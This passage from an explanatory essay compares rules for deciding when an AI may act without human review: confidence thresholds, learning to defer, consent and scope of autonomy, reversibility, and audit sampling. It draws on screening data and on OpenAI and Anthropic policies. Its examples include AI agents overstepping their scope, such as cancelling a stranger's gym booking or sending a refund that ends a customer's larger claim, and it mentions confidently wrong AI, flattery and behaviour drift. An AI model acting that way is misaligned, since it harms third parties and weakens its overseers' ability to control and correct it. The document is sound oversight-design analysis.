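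Stakes are only one part of the earlier cost model, which also includes how often the AI errs and whether a reviewer would notice. Small losses can also add up. If an office wrongly refuses €50 to each of 100,000 people, it withholds €5 million, but each refusal is too small to reach a reviewer.

### How sure the AI is

In the simplest confidence test, the AI acts when it is, say, at least 95 per cent sure and passes other cases to a person. This works only if the AI's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 95 per cent of the decisions it is 95 per cent sure of are right.

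A method called learning to defer also considers how well the person would do. Let *a* be the AI's chance of deciding a particular case correctly, *h* the chance that a person deciding it afresh would be correct, *L* the loss from a mistake and *c* the cost of involving the person. The case should go to the person when

(*h* − *a*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a mistake costs €5,000 and a caseworker's time costs €40 per application. If the AI is 70 per cent likely to be right about a muddled application and the caseworker 65 per cent, the AI should keep it. If the AI is 95 per cent likely to be right about another and the caseworker 98 per cent, the caseworker should take it, because the improvement is worth €150, which is more than the caseworker's time costs. The AI therefore keeps the case it is less sure about. However, to estimate *h*, the caseworker's chance of being right, an office needs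 many past cases where it knows both the caseworker's decision and the right answer, and it seldom has these for refusals.

Breast screening programmes do have such records. In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, Verboom and colleagues (2025) used 41,469 past examinations from the Dutch screening programme to simulate a simpler test based on the AI's confidence. The AI decided alone when it was certain, which was in 38 per cent of examinations, and two radiologists read the rest. This combination found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for radiologists alone, and recalled almost the same share of women for more tests. Unlike the benefit-burden rule, the confidence test let the AI recall women, as well as clear them, without a radiologist's review.

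A simulation on old scans can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the difficult ones. The test also can't catch an AI that is confidently wrong, like the agent in the off-switch game that is certain its favour will help. An AI can also be right about the question it was given when that question leaves something out. An insurer's software may be certain that a scan fails the written criteria, but the patient may have a good reason for an exception.

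### What someone agreed to in advance

OpenAI comes close to rejecting the benefit-burden rule for favours. It requires an assistant to stay within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop and ask. Before booking a business trip to London, for instance, the assistant proposes the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. Once the user agrees, it needn't ask about every booking.

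The assistant may not leave that scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's "best interest". If a user is in a dispute with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say but must never contact the colleague on its own initiative. It also may not act to benefit humanity directly unless someone tells it to.

OpenAI added these principles on scope and side effects in September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026), last updated in August 2026, mention no later change to them. The notes allow the agreement to be implicit, so a company could treat signing up as consent to almost anything. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

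Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider, when weighing harms, whether a risk falls only on people who have consented to it. Claude should also apply more scrutiny to instructions that unlock behaviour than to instructions to be more careful.

This resembles the benefit-burden rule, but it depends on whether an instruction restricts Claude or permits it to do more, not on who gains from the action. A shop that tells Claude never to give refunds restricts it and burdens customers, while a shop that lets Claude refund up to €200 permits something customers would like. Claude should be warier of the permission. That makes sense as protection against people who impersonate the shop, since a false restriction usually does less damage than a false permission, but it doesn't protect a customer who is owed a refund.

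Consent has to come from someone entitled to give it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not whether anyone validly granted that authority. In the gym waitlist incident, for example, Andrew's login worked but gave him no right over a stranger's booking.

People also tire of giving permission. OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching the work, which is sensible as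 long as they can step in before anything irreversible happens.

The test is of little use for burdens people must accept, such as a tax bill or a refusal, because hardly anyone would consent to them.

### Four awkward cases

The cases in the table are a housing grant paid in full, an insurer's refusal of a scan, the place on the gym waitlist, and a refund nobody requested. In the refund case, a washing machine has flooded a customer's kitchen and caused €900 of damage. The manufacturer's AI sends her €100. Under a valid term, she loses her right to claim more unless she returns the money within 14 days.

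For simplicity, the first column applies the benefit-burden rule by type of decision. Under the stakes test, anything worth over €1,000 needs review, and the scan costs €800. The AI is 98 per cent sure in every case and needs to be 95 per cent sure to act. The consent test depends only on whether the person the decision concerns, or the agent's user, requested the outcome.

| Case | Benefit-burden | Reversibility | Stakes | Confidence | Consent |
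|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing grant of €6,000 | Acts alone | Review | Review | Acts alone | Acts alone |
| Refused scan | Review | Acts alone | Acts alone | Acts alone | Review |
| Moving up the waitlist by cancelling a booking | Acts alone | Review | Acts alone | Acts alone | Acts alone |
| Refund that ends a larger claim | Acts alone | Review | Acts alone | Acts alone | Review |

If the grant should go out at once and the other three need a check, the stakes test gets every case wrong. It does better if we measure the scan's stakes by the patient's health instead of the price. The confidence test gets only the grant right, because the AI is certain that each action follows its instructions, not that it is fair to the stranger or the customer.

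The benefit-burden rule and the reversibility test each get two cases right, with no overlap. The rule's forecast version could also flag the waitlist and the refund for review, but only if the AI counted the stranger's loss in the first case and noticed the term about further claims in the second.

The consent test does best, getting three of the four cases right. It fails on the waitlist case because the user asked to move up but nobody asked the stranger. Requiring consent from everyone the action burdens would fix that, but the AI would first have to work out who those people are. The forecast version of the benefit-burden rule has the same problem. Four hand-picked cases can't rank the tests in general. On a set of near-certain tax calculations, for example, the confidence test would do much better than consent.

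### Putting the tests together

An organisation could let its AI act alone only when the outcome is favourable, reversible and affects no one else. This rule would require review of the refused scan, the cancelled booking and the refund. Read strictly, it would also delay the housing grant, because the office may not get its money back from the landlord and other applicants need the same budget.

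Each added condition reduces the share of actions an AI can take without review. Suppose 80 per cent of an agent's actions are favourable, 90 per cent are reversible and 70 per cent affect nobody else. If these features are independent, about 50 per cent of its actions (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7) meet all three conditions. The real share might be higher, because actions that meet one condition probably tend to meet the others.

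Redesigning an action can work better than sending it to a person for review. The manufacturer could pay the €100 without ending the customer's other claims. The housing office could have the landlord return the deposit to the office when the tenancy ends, so it could recover at least part of the grant. It could also treat spending within an approved budget as taking nothing from other applicants. No similar redesign would work for the cancelled booking.

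Reversibility also affects when a check should happen. In a model by Li and colleagues, each step of a long task has at least a 95 per cent chance of being right if the earlier steps were. A run of 13 steps then has at least a 51 per cent chance of containing no errors, but at 14 steps the guaranteed minimum falls below 50 per cent. An organisation that wants at least even odds of an error-free run would check every 13 steps.

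For a task of 100 steps, that means eight checks. If each check repairs 99 per cent of the faulty work it receives, the chance that at least one check fails is below 4 per cent. A single check at the end has less than a 1 per cent chance of failing. This generously assumes that the mistakes accumulated over 100 steps are as easy to repair as those from 13. Even then, a final check can't recall a sent email or restore a deleted database, so leaving the check until the end makes sense only when every earlier step is reversible.

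The combined rule still misses flattery, as well as harms that nobody recognised when deciding what counts as favourable. To find these problems, someone has to look at actions the AI took alone.

### How many clean cases are enough?

An auditor can estimate how many unreviewed actions are wrong by checking a random sample. If a share *e* of them is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of finding none in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. So an auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

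Setting (1 − *e*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *e* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Sixty cases without an error put the error rate below 5 per cent, and 3,000 put it below 0.1 per cent. The rule applies only when the auditor finds no errors. A single error in 300 cases raises the upper limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

Caseworkers at the imaginary housing office would have time for such an audit. They can do 50 reviews a month on top of the refusals, so they could check 300 grants in six months. If 2 per cent of grants were wrong, they would expect to find about six errors and would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of finding none.

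That calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong grant. If caseworkers spot only 70 per cent of them, 300 clean files show only that the true error rate is below about 1.4 per cent, not 1 per cent. An office that makes 9,600 grants a year could then be making more than 130 mistakes a year even though its audit found none.

A random sample is also likely to miss rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 does terrible damage, 300 checks have only a 3 per cent chance of including one. An office could check every unusually large grant as well as the random sample. Neither the AI nor anyone whose work the audit judges should choose the cases.

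The result describes the system only as it was when the auditor drew the sample. A new model, a changed form or a tip shared among applicants could raise the error rate the following week. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue more broadly that supervision after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage risk when AI acts autonomously. They discuss research suggesting that an agent's behaviour can drift as its interactions accumulate. This is a strong objection to relying on audits for irreversible actions. It matters less when the office can still reverse the errors it finds. Sampling 50 grants a month would also reveal a large change sooner than one audit a year.

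Personal agents are harder to audit. A user whose agent runs ten errands a week would need 30 weeks to collect 300 cases, and probably wouldn't check them all. The company could pool cases from thousands of users, but its auditors would then be reading people's messages and purchase records. The auditors would need the users' permission, and users who agree may use their agents differently from those who don't.

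### Slow and hard to follow

People subject to a combined rule may find it slow and confusing. Li and colleagues grade tasks on four features: how easily someone can verify the output, how long and irreversible the task is, how much people dispute its goal, and how much accountability it needs. They describe five kinds of oversight, and one task can need several. They concede that the grades are qualitative judgments, so two careful offices could grade the same task differently.

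Software can answer three questions almost as quickly as one, so most of the delay comes from actions waiting for a person to review them. If half of a user's errands need approval, the user may start approving them without reading, as OpenAI fears. An office that sends most of its grants to caseworkers will have a backlog again.

Designers can reduce the confusion by applying the three conditions once to each type of action, before the AI starts work. Canadian officials do something similar when they complete their questionnaire for a system rather than for each applicant. The resulting list will still miss dangers like Mei's spa booking, so someone has to revise it when an audit finds a mistake.

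A simple rule is also easier for outsiders to enforce. A housing applicant who is refused can ask whether a person reviewed the decision, and the office can name the reviewer. She would find it much harder to prove that the AI misjudged whether its decision was reversible or affected someone else.
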